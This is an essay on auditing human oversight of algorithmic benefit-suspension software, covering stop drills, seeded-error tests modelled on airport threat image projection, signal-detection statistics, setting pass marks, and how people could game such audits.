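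Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it planned. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. At present, critics usually have to show that overseers failed, after the harm has happened. The proposal is still relevant because, as Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in US rules for government AI, from the White House's policy framework to new state legislation.

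Some overseers do catch errors. Green mentions a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which staff who screened calls about possible child abuse overrode many of an algorithm's wrong scores. The reviewers of default judgments also caught most of their AI assistant's mistakes. An agency still has reason to test its oversight, because it can't know in advance whether its staff will do as well as these reviewers or as badly as the radiologists who were given misleading mammogram suggestions.

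An agency could test overseers before it starts using a new system by asking staff to review old claims with the software's output attached. But a small council may not be able to afford a proper study, and while it gathers evidence, families have to live with the old process, which might make more mistakes than the new one. Public approval also gives little protection to people the public dislikes, since voters might approve a harsh system for people suspected of benefit fraud.

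### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* places checklists and empirical tests at opposite ends of a range of approaches. With a checklist, an auditor turns Article 14 into items to tick off, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether anyone has made her aware that she tends to overtrust the system, and whether "there is a stop button". In an empirical test, researchers have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately. Researchers can also compare designs, for example by giving two groups of overseers different explanations.

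A checklist is inexpensive, and an auditor can use it without being a psychologist. But nobody can write a complete one, because the possible items are endless, such as the maximum length of an overseer's shift. More seriously, an organization can satisfy every item while its oversight fails. If the benefits office trained its officers, warned them about automation bias and installed a stop button that left existing suspensions in place, it would pass all three items.

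An empirical test measures what overseers do, but it needs people who know how to design and interpret such studies. One study is often not enough for a reliable conclusion, and the results from one office may not apply to another. Results can also go out of date when the provider updates the software or experienced officers leave. A later version of *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* mentions the timing of repeat tests as a further complication.

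Neither approach works well where there is no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and a system can't satisfy all of them at once.

The 2025 paper suggests combining the approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This would miss some of the worst cases, because the office with the useless stop button clearly passes the checklist and so wouldn't be tested. It would be safer to fail any office that doesn't pass the checklist and test all those that do. The draft European standard has a clause on testing for automation bias, so some testing may become routine.

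### Running the test

The auditor first needs to know who is supposed to do what. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for this, with questions about which signals overseers receive, how often they look at them, how they decide and which interventions they have. The office's answers give the auditor a list of claims to check, and it makes sense to start with those that are easiest to test.

The auditor can begin by tracing one override to its effect. An officer lifts a test suspension, and the auditor follows the change from the software to the payment file and then to the bank. A second check the next morning would show whether the software has rescored the claim overnight and restored the suspension. The auditor should stop only when money arrives in a test account.

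The auditor should also have a case officer override a decision from her ordinary account, without phoning anyone for permission. A demonstration by an administrator or the vendor's engineer shows only that the function exists. Gaube and colleagues count access and permissions as part of an overseer's authority, so if the software blocks her, the auditor should report a failure of oversight and not just an IT problem.

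The auditor next runs a stop drill, asking the person named in the office's documents, without warning, to halt the system and timing how long it takes. The auditor then checks what happens to that morning's suspensions and that week's payments, and whether staff can restart the software without losing work. The office should first rehearse on a copy of the system, because a bad drill could delay real rent payments.

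Even the goal of the drill may be unclear. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2026) describes a week-long research seminar where a group working on hiring software struggled to define a "safe state" for a system that doesn't operate in real time. If an office hasn't decided what should happen to pending suspensions, it is much better to find that out during a drill than in an emergency.

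The auditor can then plant errors among the cases that officers review, and record which ones they notice and which corrections take effect. This step costs the most and has little point if the trace has already shown that an override changes nothing.

Finally, the auditor should interview staff about what happened after they overrode the system. A manager may have questioned them, or the extra time may have counted against their targets. EDPS wants external audits to examine whether an organisation's culture encourages people to challenge automated outputs, which is hard to tell from logs. EDPS reports that some managers in Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited staff from changing the algorithm's profiles because the managers feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The interviews should take place without managers present and include officers who have never overridden the system.

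### Fictional guns in real luggage

Airports already use seeded errors to test the people who watch their X-ray screens. The idea is older than airport screening, and *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces it to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. In 2000, Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* reported that the US Federal Aviation Administration was introducing a version called threat image projection.

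Baggage-screening software can add a fake gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. A screener who sees a threat presses a button, and the software immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added image, so that the fake threat doesn't distract from a real one. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests the technique as a way to keep overseers of automated decisions attentive.

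In 2025, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' scores on fictional threats reflect how well they find real ones. They analysed almost 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fictional threats were also more likely to find the real items. However, screeners found a larger share of the fictional threats than of the real items, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90 per cent of real items.

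The study also shows how many seeded errors are needed to test one person fairly. About 100 images per screener were enough to roughly distinguish stronger from weaker performers, if the images were hard enough. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability when the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. On average, that standard required 214 images, and the highest one they considered required 481.

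People are more likely to miss rare things, and the fictional threats are partly meant to make threats less rare. This helps an office that plants errors all year round. But it makes the results of a single test look too good, because officers who encounter more errors than usual may also notice a larger share of them.

Tiredness can also affect the results of a test. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more after ten minutes, and got worse at an increasing rate. An auditor who planted every error at the start of a shift would probably overestimate how well officers do later.

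### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Over five weeks, officers at the benefits office review 2,000 suspensions, of which 100 are seeded errors. The seeded claims belong to fictional families with test bank accounts, so no real family can lose money. The other 1,900 suspensions are real, and a separate team has confirmed they are correct.

The officers flag 62 of the 100 errors and wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 correct suspensions. A flag starts a correction, but only 40 of the 62 corrections take effect before the payment stops.

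| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, or detection | 62 ÷ 100 | 62%, roughly plus or minus 10 points |
| False-alarm rate | 95 ÷ 1,900 | 5% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | z(0.62) − z(0.05) | About 1.95 |
| Effective intervention | 40 ÷ 100 | 40%, roughly plus or minus 10 points |

The hit rate is the share of errors that officers notice. It has a margin of error because they might have done better or worse with a different 100 errors. For a hit rate of 0.62 on 100 planted errors, the usual formula for a 95 per cent margin gives 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100), or about 0.095. To halve the margin, the auditor would have to plant four times as many errors.

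The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because an officer who flagged every suspension would catch every error. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two to measure how well officers can tell wrong suspensions from correct ones. It equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Here d′ is z(0.62) − z(0.05), or about 0.31 − (−1.64) = 1.95. Officers who flagged correct and wrong suspensions equally often would score zero.

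Suppose another team flagged 90 of the 100 errors, but also about 480 of the correct suspensions. Its sensitivity would also be 1.95, because it tells the cases apart equally well but needs less evidence before raising a flag. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as gathering evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. The office should decide how much evidence is enough, instead of leaving it to each officer. To raise sensitivity, the office would have to give officers better information, more time or better training.

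The test also makes the officers' flags look more accurate than they would be in normal work. In the test, 62 of 157 flags are right, or about 40 per cent. In an ordinary week with four wrong suspensions among 400, the same officers would raise about 22 flags, and only two or three would be right. A manager who didn't expect this drop might conclude that the officers had become careless.

For 22 of the families in the test, an officer spotted the error but the payment still stopped. Counting only flags would treat these cases as successes and give oversight a success rate of 62 per cent. The auditor should trace each of the 22 cases to find out what went wrong. For example, some flags may have waited too long for a team leader, and others may have missed the noon deadline on Thursday.

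The office can use this to decide where to spend its money. If training raised detection from 62 to 80 errors but the delays remained, about 52 corrections would arrive in time. If the office removed the delays and left detection unchanged, all 62 would arrive in time.

### What should the pass mark be, and who should set it?

Statistics can't settle whether 40 per cent is good enough. If the software wrongly suspends payments to four families a week, officers who perform at this level will correct one or two of these errors on average, and the other families will miss their rent. Langer and colleagues write that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight "requires normative judgment".

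A reasonable minimum is that an AI system should do less harm with its overseers than without them. The seminar participants suggested measuring the system's performance both ways. In an ordinary week at the benefits office, officers would correct 1.6 wrongful suspensions on average. If every false alarm also lifted a suspension, they would let through about 20 invalid claims. Oversight would then do more good than harm only if the office considered a wrongful suspension at least twelve times as bad as a wrongful payment. That may well be right when a family could lose its home, but the office should have to state that judgment openly. It could also improve the ratio of corrections to false alarms by having a second officer check each flag, provided this didn't cause more delay.

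The provider and the office shouldn't set the pass mark themselves, because both benefit from a low one. An auditor has no mandate to decide how many families may lose their rent. Under Green's proposal, the office would suggest a standard and defend it in public, and an elected body could then approve or reject it. For private companies, a regulator could make that decision. As a precedent, the EU prescribes additional training for airport screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

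Whoever sets the pass mark should do so before the test. *How to Test for Compliance* warns that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the "best possible" option. For example, an office that scored 40 per cent could easily find reasons why a higher score was unrealistic.

The rules should also cover uncertain results. If the pass mark for detection were 70 per cent, the office's result of 62 per cent, plus or minus 10 points, would be neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. When a family could lose its home because of a mistake, the office should have to show that even the low end of the range is above the pass mark. This would give it a reason to pay for a larger test.

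The mark should apply to the office, not to individual officers. If five officers shared the work, each would have seen only about 20 of the seeded errors, far fewer than the 100 that Buser and colleagues needed for even a rough comparison. Disciplining officers over 20 cases would often punish bad luck, and it would also give them a strong reason to cheat.

### How can people game the test?

A provider could most easily game the test by planting errors that any officer would notice, so somebody else should choose the errors. UK regulations cover threat image projection for cabin baggage. According to QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, the company, an outside contractor, has supported this work for over 20 years and manages the images.

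Officers may also learn to recognise the seeded cases. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which airport screeners thought that about a third of the fictional threats looked unrealistic. A fictional family could be just as obvious if it had no earlier letters on file. The auditor could avoid this by altering copies of old claims and changing the personal details, instead of inventing families.

Even realistic cases become familiar with time. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from better screening and how much from familiarity with the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its images every year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of them, starting with the easiest, when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

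An office that knows the dates of a test can bring in extra staff or tell officers to flag anything doubtful. An auditor could detect the extra flagging from the false-alarm rate, but Buser and colleagues had no usable data on false alarms, so an airport with a similar system might not notice it. It would be fair to tell officers, as airports do, that tests take place, but not when. Spreading the test errors over several months would make extra staffing too expensive to sustain.

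Regular tests can also teach people to look for the test instead of the danger. If screeners see threats only as projected images, they may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projected threat. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports still need covert tests with real objects. Similarly, the benefits office could have an auditor pose as a member of the public and apply for housing support from a flat in a divided building. This would test the software, the officer and the payment system together.

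A seeded test measures only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An auditor who had never heard of a landlord splitting a building into two flats wouldn't have included that case, and the office might have passed while families in such buildings went on losing their rent. Successful appeals and officers' comments are good sources of errors to plant in the next test.
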